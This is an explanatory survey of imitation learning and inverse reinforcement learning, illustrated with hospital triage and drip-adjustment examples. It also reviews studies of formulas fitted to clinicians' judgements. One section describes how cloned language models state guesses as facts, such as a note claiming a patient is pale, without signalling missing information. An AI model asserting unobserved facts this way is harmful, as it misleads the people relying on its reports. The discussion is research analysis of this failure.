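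The proof uses two systems that can't be distinguished from the demonstrations. The expert's corrections for one would destabilise the other. A copy that did nothing would be safe in both, but it would not be imitating the expert. Any copy that follows a smooth, fixed rule and matches the expert's actions must therefore make errors grow in one of the two. In a 30-step simulation of such a case, doing nothing eventually worked better than every trained policy. If small deviations can grow on their own, no method that learns only from records can avoid exponential growth in errors.

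Many robot engineers use "action chunking", in which a policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out before using a new observation. Simchowitz and colleagues found that this reduced the drift in their simulation. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) shows that errors can grow as fast as $2^H$ over $H$ steps when a policy uses only the current situation, but at most about $(k+1)^{H/k}$ when it chooses $k$ actions at a time and fits the expert well over the whole chunk. For 20 steps in chunks of five, that is a factor of about 1,300 instead of about a million.

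Chunking seems to help because it predicts the expert's actions from earlier situations, which the copy's latest errors haven't yet affected, rather than because it leaves fewer decisions to get wrong. In the paper, policies that made a new decision at every step but based it on an older situation worked about as well as chunking.

More varied demonstrations help too. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning avoids the problem if the expert's records, unlike the kart player's near-identical laps, cover a wide enough range of situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) also pairs chunking with records collected to cover more situations.

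### Experts who slip

Sriraman and colleagues identify another exception, which also affects language models. Suppose the nurse makes a random slip in one drip adjustment out of ten, and the hospital wants a copy that behaves like the nurse without the slips. Given enough records, low-temperature sampling can remove such slips from a single decision. But in a long task, a copy that never slips soon reaches situations that the nurse rarely reached. If each slip puts the patient on a different course, only about one record in 200 shows the fiftieth adjustment after 49 good ones, and only about one in 34,000 shows the hundredth after 99 good ones.

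The paper proves that the number of records needed can grow exponentially with task length once slips are so frequent that a typical run contains at least one. If the learner can instead ask the expert about situations it has reached itself, the number of rounds grows only polynomially, even though the expert's answers still contain slips.

The paper tests this with language models. In a method called on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model supplies its probabilities for each token, much as the player labels the kart's situations in DAgger. One test used a sum of 31 numbers and a teacher corrupted 20% of the time, and another used school mathematics problems and a teacher whose answers were highly random. In both, the paper's version of the method did much better than cloning. With a clean teacher, the two methods did about equally well.

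### What the expert saw

More demonstrations don't help a model imitate an expert if they all omit the fact that decided the expert's action. Suppose two emergency patients have identical entries for age, complaint, pulse and blood pressure, but one of them is pale. The nurse correctly assigns the pale patient to triage level 2 and the other to level 3, but the hospital's form has no box for pallor. If half of all such patients are pale, the records show an even split between the two levels. A model that reproduces this split perfectly gives each level a probability of 0.5 and is right half the time, while the nurse is right every time.

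Low-temperature sampling doesn't help here, because the two levels are equally common. Nor does DAgger, because the nurse's corrections also depend on pallor, which the model can't see. If only a fifth of these patients are pale, a model that assigns levels in the same proportions as the nurse is right 68% of the time. One that always picks the more common level is right 80% of the time, but it wrongly assigns every pale patient to level 3.

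Earlier events sometimes contain clues to the missing information. Bagnell describes an aircraft that learned from a human pilot to fly between trees but relied only on its current camera view. It would dodge a tree, lose sight of it, and then hit it sideways while avoiding the next one. Bagnell suggests giving such systems a memory.

A copy can also go wrong by relying on something the expert did not use. Suppose the file notes whether each patient has a drip line in the arm. Nurses insert the line after deciding that a patient is urgent, so this entry predicts their rating almost perfectly, and training will make the copy depend on it. Once the copy takes over, it assesses patients before any nurse has judged them, so none has a line and it rates them all as not urgent. Researchers call it causal confusion when a copy learns from something that accompanies the expert's decision instead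 of what led to it.

The expert's previous action can mislead a copy in the same way. If a nurse leaves the drip alone at 95 of 100 checks, a copy that never adjusts it matches the nurse's action 95% of the time. Testing on more of the same records would not expose either fault.

Adding outcomes to the file may not solve this, because the missing fact may affect the outcome as well as the action. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, gives the example of airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise during holidays, so a system trained without data on holidays may treat higher prices as a cause of higher sales. In the triage file, patients whom nurses rated urgent would die more often than others with the same entries, because more of them were pale. A system trained on these outcomes might treat the urgent rating as a cause of death.

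Statisticians call such a hidden cause a confounder. One way to deal with it is to find a variable that changes the action but affects the outcome only through that action. For airlines, Shao suggests the price of fuel. For triage, it might be which nurse was on duty, if some nurses are stricter than others and patients can't choose between them. Where no such variable exists, Shao instead imitates an expert who could see some of what the records lack, and has the copy infer it from the history of each case. The method guarantees a limit on how far the copy can fall short of the expert, but only under assumptions about the hidden causes that a hospital may find hard to check.

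### Copying an expert's confidence

An expert who knows more than the copy also teaches it to sound surer than it should. *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, an essay on an AI safety forum, sets out the argument. Write $u$ for what the expert saw and the copy can't, such as pallor, $s$ for the rest of the situation, and $a$ for the action. The best possible copy is

$$\hat\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_{u} p(u \mid s)\,\pi^*(a \mid s, u)$$

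where $p(u \mid s)$ is the probability of $u$ given everything else. Choosing an action from this formula gives the same results as guessing $u$ and then acting as if the guess were an observation.

Suppose the nurse also writes notes, and a language model learns to write them from the same form. In half of the cases described above, the model will write that the patient looks pale, without having seen the patient. Its probabilities are accurate, since half of these patients are pale, but each note states a guess as a fact, and a doctor reading it can't tell. The nurse didn't need to ask whether the patient was pale, so the model doesn't learn to ask. The essay argues that this is one source of language models' false statements, and an especially dangerous one because nothing signals that information is missing.

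The same problem arises when the expert and the copy have the same information but different abilities. A model that copies someone who is good at mental arithmetic will use a calculator too rarely. If the expert knows less than the copy, the copy asks unnecessary questions and then ignores what it learned, so its decision is as poor as the expert's. This is usually less harmful, but it could lead people to underestimate the system.

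Demonstrators could instead ask questions whenever the model would need to, but they would have to know what the model knows. The essay suggests that training on rewards helps, because an overconfident system earns less reward. That depends on how the reward is set. If a correct rating earns 1 and both a wrong rating and a request for more information earn 0, guessing is always at least as good as asking. Penalising wrong ratings more heavily than questions would remove this incentive. The essay also warns that rewards cause their own problems, and that cloning followed by reward training could produce a system with the faults of both methods or of neither.

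### How the expert became an expert

Demonstrations also leave out the expert's aims, which people can only infer from the actions, and how the expert became skilled. A triage nurse with twenty years of experience has learned from thousands of patients and will go on learning. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, and notes that most current AI systems lack it. A language model normally keeps nothing from one conversation to the next.

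In March 2026 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that imitation can't supply the ability to keep improving. Byrnes's main example is a program from 2013 that learned to play Atari games by trial and error, changing its weights (the adjustable numbers that determine what a neural network does) as it played. Byrnes imagines training a language-model-style network to predict this program's moves over a million rounds of improvement, from random play to expert play, then freezing the network's weights and having it play whichever move it predicts the program would make next. Byrnes expects the network to reproduce the kinds of play it has seen, but not to keep improving beyond them as the original program could.

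The original learner improves through millions of changes to its weights, each building on earlier ones. A copy trained to imitate it has fixed weights, so to improve in the same way it would have to simulate those changes in the temporary values it computes while reading its input. An ideal learner with unlimited computing power could discover the original's learning procedure and run it. Byrnes thinks a real network can't, because the only practical way to find out what millions of learning steps will produce is to carry them out. A developer who does that is running the learning procedure itself and no longer relying on imitation.

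For people, this means that a model might imitate someone who has spent a month studying a new branch of mathematics, if its data includes such people, but that wouldn't enable it to spend years developing a field absent from the data. Byrnes accepts that a model might reproduce what brilliant people could do in a minute, since they learn little in that time. The argument also doesn't claim that language models are unintelligent or could never lead to superintelligence.

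Some critics replied that a model can learn by taking notes. It could work out a new idea, write down an explanation and read it back later, so that each idea builds on the last without any change to the weights. In response, Byrnes imagined training a model on text with every trace of linear algebra removed, then giving it a linear algebra textbook to read. He predicted that the model could not go beyond the book, because each chapter makes sense only to a reader who has absorbed the earlier ones, and the model's own notes would be more text of the same kind. Nobody had run this experiment at the time, and critics thought a model could learn to write notes suited to its own way of reading.

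Others argued that a long enough context, the text a model can take into account at once, could replace changing the weights, because the temporary values stored for that text also affect everything the model does next. Byrnes replied that a standard language model processes text through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many new concepts it can build on top of one another before it writes the next word. One critic responded that this limit would come from the network's design, not from imitation, and that a network with a very large memory that it updates as it reads might not have it. Byrnes agreed that this is possible in principle but doubted that training would ever produce such a network.

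Researchers have trained networks on the full learning history of another program to test whether they pick up the ability to learn. Byrnes objects that these studies don't show a copy discovering strategies better than any in its training data. Learning a good strategy faster than the original program did is weaker evidence, because the training data already shows that program finding it. One commenter reported success on a very small scale, with a network that was trained to imitate a standard method for choosing among several slot machines over 50 rounds and continued to learn correctly up to round 100. This is evidence against the claim that imitation can never transfer a learning procedure, but it involves far less learning than a career in nursing or mathematics.

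The remaining reply was that developers can keep training the model, for example on records of its own successful work. One critic expected occasional retraining of this kind to be enough for continual learning. Byrnes doesn't dispute that it would count as continual learning, though he doubts that language models could invent useful new concepts this way without outside help. But selecting the successful work adds information about outcomes, just as a hospital would by keeping only the records of patients who did well.

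## Inferring an expert's values from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an expert's aim from their behaviour and express it as a reward. For example, a tired nurse who misjudges a patient is still trying to get the sickest people to a doctor first. Cloning copies the misjudgement without capturing the aim. A system that could infer the aim from the nurse's decisions could look for better ways to achieve it, so the nurse's skill would no longer limit its performance.

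Knowing the aim would also help in situations that the demonstrations rarely cover. The records of the nurse with the drip contain few dangerous readings, but the aim of keeping blood pressure near normal still applies there. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour its standard form. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, quotes their view that a reward is often "a much more parsimonious description of behavior" than a policy.

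### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell assumed that the expert acts optimally, but even then, more than one reward can fit the same behaviour. If every outcome earned zero, for example, the nurse's decisions would be optimal, but so would the opposite decisions. To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell suggested picking a reward under which the expert's policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible, which is a sensible rule of thumb but not evidence about what the nurse wants.

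Later work often assumes instead that the expert chooses better actions more often than worse ones, according to a fixed formula. This rules out the all-zero reward for anyone who doesn't act at random. It still leaves a large family of rewards. Take any reward $r(s,a)$ that fits the behaviour, and any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each situation. Then the following reward fits equally well:

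$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the next situation and $\beta$ is a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The new reward adds a bonus for entering a situation and subtracts it for leaving. Over a whole run, these changes cancel except for an amount fixed by the starting point, which no action can change.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the theorem that behaviour identifies a reward only up to changes of this kind, however much data there is. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to very general sets of situations and actions, and adds that the reward is also undetermined in situations the expert never reaches. So the nurse's records can't show how bad a particular blood pressure is if it never occurs while the nurse is on duty.

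This ambiguity is harmless as long as the system works where the expert worked, because all the rewards in the family lead to the same behaviour there. It can cause problems when the system is used somewhere else. Suppose the inferred reward adds ten points when a patient is put in the resuscitation room and subtracts ten when the patient leaves. In the nurse's hospital, every patient leaves the room, so the points cancel. In a hospital where patients stay in that room for the rest of their treatment, the ten points would never be subtracted, so the software would be rewarded for filling the room with people who don't need it.

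Recent papers offer several ways to narrow the family. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) adds a convention that selects one reward from each equivalent set, so the answer is unique but not necessarily the expert's own reward. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that the reward has a simple structure, such as being zero in most situations. For a system that will be used in new environments, the most useful result may be one from 2022 that *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes. If experts work in several environments where actions have sufficiently different effects, the inferred reward will carry over to new ones even though it is still not fully identified.

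### Matching what the expert achieves

A learner may not need the true reward if it only has to do as well as the expert. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $k$ features of the situation, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, and that the learner knows the features $\phi$ but not the weights $w$. For the drip, the features might record whether the pressure is too low and whether it is too high. The vector $\mu(\pi)$ contains the expected discounted total of each feature under policy $\pi$, and $\mu_E$ contains the expert's totals. The value of a policy is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$.

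Suppose the learner finds a policy $\tilde\pi$ whose totals are within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the expert's. For any weights whose length is at most 1,

$$\big|\,w\cdot\mu(\tilde\pi) - w\cdot\mu_E\,\big| \;\le\; \|w\|\,\|\mu(\tilde\pi)-\mu_E\| \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

So the copy does about as well as the expert under every reward in the class, including the true one. Suppose the nurse's patients have low pressure 6% of the time and high pressure 4% of the time. A copy with the same percentages gets the same score as the nurse, whether the nurse thinks low pressure is nine times as bad as high pressure or the other way round.

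The method finds such a policy by trial and error, usually in a simulator:

1. Start with an arbitrary policy.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. If that margin is at most $\varepsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and return to step 2.

At the end, a suitable random mixture of the policies in the collection matches the expert's totals. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* compares the second step to training a classifier to tell the expert from all the learner's attempts so far. Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of demonstrations needed grows only slightly faster than the number of features and doesn't depend on the number of possible situations. In a simulated grid of 128 by 128 squares, their method came close to the expert's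 performance with far fewer demonstrations than a program that repeated the expert's recorded actions and moved at random where it had none.

They also tested it on a simulated motorway, using two minutes of driving in each of five styles. The method copied both a driver who avoided collisions and one who hit as many cars as possible. The aggressive driver was in collision about 12% of the time, and the copy about 13%. The inferred weights mostly looked sensible, with collisions weighted negatively for the careful driver and positively for the aggressive one. But for a driver who stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars, the method gave collisions a slightly positive weight. The guarantee covers performance, and Abbeel and Ng say that the method may never recover the expert's reward.

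The same inequality limits the difference in both directions, so a copy that matches the expert's totals can't do much better than the expert under any reward in the class. If the nurse lets the pressure fall 6% of the time through inattention, the copy will let it fall 6% of the time too. Although the method uses reinforcement learning, its target is still the expert's level, because the reward it optimises comes entirely from the expert's behaviour. A designer could choose the best policy from the collection by hand, as Abbeel and Ng did in the driving test, but that adds a person's judgement of the results.

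### Knowing which features are good

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, remove the upper limit by adding one kind of information, namely whether more of each feature is good or bad. The learner still doesn't know how much each feature matters. They treat the problem as a game in which the learner picks a policy $\psi$ and an opponent then picks the weights that make it look worst beside the expert:

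$$v^* = \max_{\psi}\;\min_{w}\;\big[\,w\cdot\mu(\psi) - w\cdot\mu_E\,\big]$$

Higher values of each feature are better, so the weights can't be negative, and they add up to 1. A learner who knew the weights first could choose the best policy for them, which is at least as good as the expert's. John von Neumann proved that the order of play doesn't change the game's value, so $v^*$ is never below zero. With enough data and training, the resulting policy beats the expert by at least $v^* - \varepsilon$.

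Suppose the learner can choose between two drip policies. The first produces low pressure 2% of the time and high pressure 5% of the time, compared with the nurse's 6% and 4%, so it would be worse than the nurse if only high pressure mattered. The second produces each 3% of the time. It is better than the nurse on both counts, by at least one percentage point whatever the weights, so the method selects it. A learner that had to match the nurse's totals would reject both policies.

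The method depends on the assumed direction of each feature being right. If the learner doesn't know whether low blood pressure is bad, the designer can include the feature twice, once with its sign reversed. The opponent can then make any change count against the learner, so $v^*$ falls to zero and the method reverts to imitating the expert. The right direction may also vary, since doctors sometimes want blood pressure low to limit bleeding.

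Syed and Schapire tested their new method on a driving simulator with a bad expert, who drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. Abbeel and Ng's method reproduced the expert's 2.23 collisions and 8 departures from the road per second. The new method drove at medium speed with no collisions or departures. It did the same without an expert, so the improvement here came from the prior knowledge that speed is good and crashes are bad, and the demonstrations had no visible effect. Demonstrations from a fast but careless expert did make a difference. The new method kept that expert's top speed and cut collisions from 1.1 to 0.5 per second.

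### Ranking the demonstrations

Another source of extra information is a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, argue that earlier methods rarely beat the expert because they look for a reward that makes the expert seem nearly optimal. Their method, T-REX, looks for a reward $\hat r$ that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. It models the probability that demonstration $j$ ranks above demonstration $i$ as

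$$P(i \prec j) = \frac{\exp\big(\sum_{s\in j}\hat r(s)\big)}{\exp\big(\sum_{s\in i}\hat r(s)\big)+\exp\big(\sum_{s\in j}\hat r(s)\big)}$$

and adjusts $\hat r$ until the formula agrees with the ranking. If the predicted totals are 1 for $i$ and 3 for $j$, the formula gives $j$ an 88% chance of ranking higher. An all-zero reward would give 50% for every pair, so a single clear ranking counts against it. Reinforcement learning then finds a policy that earns as much of the inferred reward as possible.

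Suppose a head nurse ranks three shifts from worst to best, and the patient's pressure was out of range 20%, 10% and 5% of the time, respectively. A reward that penalises time out of range explains the ranking and also implies that 1% would be better still, although nobody achieved it. But if the better shifts also involved more adjustments to the drip, a reward for making adjustments would explain the ranking just as well.

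Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games, with twelve demonstrations per game from partly trained game-playing programs. They hid the score from the learner and used it only to rank the demonstrations. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games. Its average score was 221 in Breakout, where the best demonstration scored 32, and 32,346 in Q\*bert, where the best scored 800. In Hero, it scored zero, while the best demonstration scored 13,235. A cloning method did worse than the average demonstration in every game.

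Some of these successes owed little to correctly inferring the aim. In Pong, the inferred reward favoured long games over winning ones. In Q\*bert, it correlated poorly with the real score, and the policy did well because it found a repeatable trick, absent from the demonstrations, for luring an enemy off the edge. The demonstrators were also weak. When novice humans supplied the demonstrations and the rankings were correct, T-REX beat the best of those demonstrations in three of five games. These results don't show that ranking excellent performances would take a system well past the best expert.

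The rankings don't need to be perfect. When Brown and colleagues paid online workers to compare videos of the games, the workers' choices matched the true order between 63% and 88% of the time, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. In simulated robot tasks, ranking a learning program's attempts from earliest to latest, on the assumption that later ones were better, worked nearly as well as using a true ranking. *TROFI* (2025), a later method, needs rankings for only some of the demonstrations.

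The formula above assumes that people rank clips by adding up the reward within each one. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car escapes with a scrape. Only the second contains any damage, so a person who added up rewards would prefer the first, but most people would presumably prefer the second because the driving was better. Knox and colleagues prove that if people judge clips by how far the decisions fall short of the best possible ones, unlimited comparisons identify a reward with the same best policies as the true one. Comparisons based on added-up reward may not identify such a reward. But people can only judge decisions this way if they can recognise a good one, which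 gets harder as the system moves beyond what they know.

### Why behaviour doesn't reveal values

Inferring a person's values from their actions requires an account of how those values lead to actions. A nurse who orders a needless test, for example, may want something unusual or may have made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this account a planner, which is a rule $p$ that turns a reward $R$ into a policy and includes all the person's biases and errors. A pair $(p, R)$ fits the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

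Their first theorem is that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward, some planner produces $\pi$ when given that reward. One such planner ignores the reward and always outputs $\pi$, which proves the theorem.

Suppose a triage nurse orders a heart tracing for every patient with chest discomfort, including young people at very low risk. All of these explanations fit the file equally well:

| What the nurse values | How the nurse decides | What software serving those values would do |
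|---|---|---|
| Finding heart attacks | Weighs the evidence | Test when the risk justifies it |
| Avoiding blame | Weighs the chance of a complaint | Test when a missing result would look bad |
| Patients' health and time | Repeats a habit from training | Drop the tests that don't help |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed list of actions | Anything at all |
| Taking exactly the recorded actions | Does whatever is most rewarding now | Copy the nurse |
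| Missing heart attacks | Weighs the evidence, then picks the worst option by these values | Withhold the tests |

More observation can't settle what the nurse values. Suppose the hospital watches what the nurse does when nobody will review the records. If the tests stop, fear of blame looks likely, but a nurse who cares about patients and gets careless without supervision would also stop. If the tests continue, the nurse may care about patients or may be acting from habit. Each new observation rules out some pairs of values and planner, but every set of values still has a planner that fits the behaviour. This ambiguity is worse than the one from bonuses that cancel, because the theorems about those bonuses assume that the learner already knows how the expert chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem remains even if the learner knows exactly what the person would do in every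 situation.

Preferring the simplest explanation is not enough to rule out the last three rows of the table, even though they look contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Given any pair that fits, a program can compute the behaviour by applying the planner to the reward, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Given the behaviour, a few more lines of program produce the nurse who values nothing and follows a list, or the nurse who values exactly the recorded actions. These odd explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.

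The same measure can't separate a set of values from its opposite. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner reverse it back takes only a few extra symbols. So a nurse who wants to find heart attacks is about as simple to describe as one who wants to miss them and always fails.

These results assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is usually more complex than the odd ones. A realistic account of a person has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from participants' social security numbers affected how much the participants would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational,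 and the same person may answer differently if the questions come in another order.

A system can still copy the nurse despite the theorem, since every row of the table predicts the same actions. The theorem becomes a problem when the system tries to do better than the nurse, because the best action then differs from row to row. Without any assumption about the planner, some reward that fits the record will make the system's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

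People infer one another's aims and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone. They also consider examining the steps that lead to a decision. Suppose Alice calls a bet at poker. She may want to win and believe, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. Her action is the same either way, but the steps that led to it would differ. To read those steps in a person, we would need to know what the activity in the brain represents.

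### Unlimited data and the model of mistakes

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on a measure of simplicity. In what he calls the easy goal inference problem, the task is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. Christiano considers even this version far from solved.

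He argues that such a table isn't enough for a system to outperform the person it describes. Data normally improves a model by making its predictions more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of a person does exactly what the person would do. To do better, the system needs to know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, so that it can leave them out. Improving its accuracy won't identify them, because a model that treats the nurse's extra test as a mistake makes the same prediction as one that treats it as good care. Christiano therefore calls the model of mistakes "the main affair". He expects it to be about as hard to write down as a complete model of human behaviour, and suspects there may be no well-defined answer to what a person without imperfections would do.

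He makes an exception for narrow tasks, where people behave nearly rationally and a simple model of error is roughly right. Driving from one place to another may qualify, but designing a city or running a company probably doesn't. Adjusting a drip is presumably closer to driving, since nearly everyone agrees on what a good reading looks like. Triage is harder, because it also requires judgments about fairness between patients and how much risk a hospital should accept.

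### When a known bias helps

One reply is to learn the biases along with the values. Rohin Shah discussed an attempt to do this in an interview with Filan (2020). People don't pursue their goals perfectly, and programmers can't write in the true pattern of errors because nobody knows it. Armstrong and Mindermann regard one such attempt as a promising first try. It starts by assuming that the person is nearly rational, which is the kind of assumption they say is necessary, and then adjusts the planner to fit the behaviour.

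Known biases can make an expert's values easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example from driving. A driver who plans well ahead might take the same route past other cars whether or not they care much about speed, so an observer can't infer that preference from the route. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake on the wrong side if they care about speed and stays in lane if they don't, so an observer who knows the driver is short-sighted can tell which preference they have.

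Researchers simulated people with eight kinds of bias in small random decision problems, each with 64 possible rewards. For every bias except a distorted view of gains and losses, some strength of the bias made the true reward easier to infer than perfectly rational behaviour did, as long as the learner used the right model of the bias. When the learner wrongly treated a systematically biased person as rational apart from random noise, its conclusions were sometimes worse than if it had ignored the behaviour. Assuming the right type of bias still helped when the assumed strength was not exact.

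A nurse with a well-understood weakness may therefore reveal more about their values than a flawless one. The simulations don't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, because the learner receives the person's bias as an input. Chan and colleagues used simulated people partly because they had no independent way to check a real person's reward, and would have had to trust volunteers' own accounts of their values.

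### Letting the learner ask

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that watching an expert work efficiently is often a poor way to learn. Someone who quickly makes a cup of coffee doesn't show a robot where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot has been left on the heat. A good teacher would explain these things, and a good learner would ask what an unfamiliar button does.

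"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" models the problem as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. Because the reward is shared, the robot doesn't start wanting coffee for itself when it sees that the person wants some. It gains by learning what the person wants, and the person gains by teaching it.

In the paper's example, a person can make two items in total, paperclips or staples, and a robot can then make either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.51 and a staple at 0.49. Acting alone, an expert would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. A robot that assumes it is watching an expert learns only that paperclips are worth more than staples. If it began with no idea of the values, its best guess is to make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth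 1.00, and the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that expert demonstrations are not always the best way to teach a robot, even when the robot expects them. In a navigation task, an expert's direct route taught the robot where the largest reward was but little else. A route that also visited a second rewarding area taught it more about what the person valued. A hospital could similarly have the nurse work through borderline cases chosen to reveal how the nurse weighs different risks, even though such cases are a small part of the job.

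*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) observes that, for complicated robot tasks, a person may find it easier to do the task well than to teach it well, because good teaching also requires thinking about how the robot learns. The teacher also has to know the reward and act on it in a way the robot can interpret. People can't always report their own reasons accurately. For example, a nurse who orders tests out of habit might sincerely say that they are for the patient's safety.

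Christiano's imaginary table already includes the answer the nurse would give to any question. Answers are behaviour too, so a system that learns values from them must assume something about when people know what they value and answer truthfully. That assumption may be easier to defend than a complete theory of the nurse's mistakes, especially if the system can ask again when an answer conflicts with what the nurse does.

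## Experiments that measure copies against the people they copied

Ranking an expert's demonstrations and asking the expert questions both add to plain imitation. How much a system needs these additions depends on how well plain copies perform, which psychologists have measured since the 1960s. They used short formulas to imitate clinicians, admissions committees and bank officers.

### Formulas fitted to a clinician's own ratings

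Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had each assessed the same 861 psychiatric patients. The clinicians saw only each patient's scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire, and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the scores to that clinician's ratings, which is behavioural cloning with a very simple policy. He did not use the patients' diagnoses to choose the weights.

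Goldberg then checked the clinicians and their formulas against the diagnoses, using correlation, which is 0 when two sets of numbers are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall together exactly. The average clinician scored 0.28 and the average formula 0.31. That is a small gain, but 25 of the 29 formulas beat the clinician they copied. Even when Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they won 72% of the comparisons. Psychologists call the replacement of a judge by a formula fitted to that judge "judgmental bootstrapping". (Statisticians use "bootstrapping" for something else.)

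Goldberg explains the gain with an equation that breaks a person's accuracy into parts:

$$r_{\text{clinician}} = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

Here $R_e$ is the correlation between the diagnoses and the best weighted sum of the scores. $R_s$ is the correlation between the clinician's ratings and the weighted sum fitted to them, and $G$ is the correlation between the two weighted sums. $C$ measures how well the clinician's departures from the fitted sum match the errors of the best one. The fitted sum's correlation with the diagnoses is $G R_e$. This leaves out the factor $R_s$, which is less than 1, but also the second term, which represents any valid insight that doesn't fit a weighted sum.

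Averaged over all 29 clinicians, $G$ was 0.68, $R_e$ 0.46, $R_s$ 0.77 and $C$ 0.08. With these values, the typical clinician's formula scores $0.68 \times 0.46 = 0.31$. The clinician scores $0.31 \times 0.77 = 0.24$ from the first term and about 0.05 from the second, or 0.29 in all, close to the measured 0.28. By departing from their own formulas, the clinicians lost about 0.07 and gained back 0.05.

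Goldberg attributes the loss to inconsistency. Clinicians get tired, bored and distracted, and may rate the same profile differently on different days. Because the equation is a weighted sum, it removes both these slips and the useless patterns that a clinician follows every time, without distinguishing between them. Similarly, a learner that can only fit straight lines doesn't copy the bumps in its teacher's estimates.

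The average of all 29 clinicians' ratings scored 0.35, higher than the typical formula fitted to a single clinician. A formula fitted to this average scored slightly lower, at 0.33, presumably because averaging had already cancelled most of the noise and the formula lost some of the clinicians' insight.

Most formulas that beat the clinician they copied still did not beat the best clinician, who scored 0.39. Only two of the 29 formulas clearly scored higher than that, and the better of the two, at 0.43, copied the third-best clinician. Goldberg could identify the best formula because he had the diagnoses. He recommends bootstrapping for settings where nobody has such records, but he saw no reliable way to tell which expert to copy in those settings.

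Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), describes a similar result from 1971 for graduate admissions in psychology at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's ratings of applicants correlated at 0.19 with the ratings professors gave the same students a few years later. A formula fitted to the committee's ratings reached 0.25. The committee's figure comes from only 23 students, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

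Evidence from a wider range of studies is stronger, though less so for experts. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks, from diagnosing heart disease to predicting marathon times. The formulas beat the people on 42 of the tasks, by an average of 0.07. The average advantage was 0.12 against novices, who were mostly students. Against experts it was 0.03, with a margin of error from −0.07 to 0.10, so experts as a group may have lost nothing by relying on their own judgement. The margins of error for novices and experts overlap, and Kaufmann and Wittmann don't claim to have shown that expertise made a difference. When they corrected a subset of the data for measurement error, the estimated advantage was larger.

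The results also vary widely by task. Formulas copied from weather forecasters had essentially no advantage over them. Forecasters find out within a day or so whether they were right, and they may already have been consistent. In one small study, clinicians who estimated people's IQ from summaries of an inkblot test beat the formulas copied from them by about 0.15, probably because they noticed combinations of signs that a weighted sum missed.

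### Formulas with random weights

If a formula succeeds because it captures an expert's knowledge and applies it consistently, then weights taken from the expert should work better than weights taken from nowhere. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, argued that they may not. Dawes and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, generated 10,000 formulas for each of five tasks. They fixed the direction of each factor in advance, so that better college grades always counted in an applicant's favour, and drew the size of each weight at random. The 1979 paper gives these average correlations with the true outcome:

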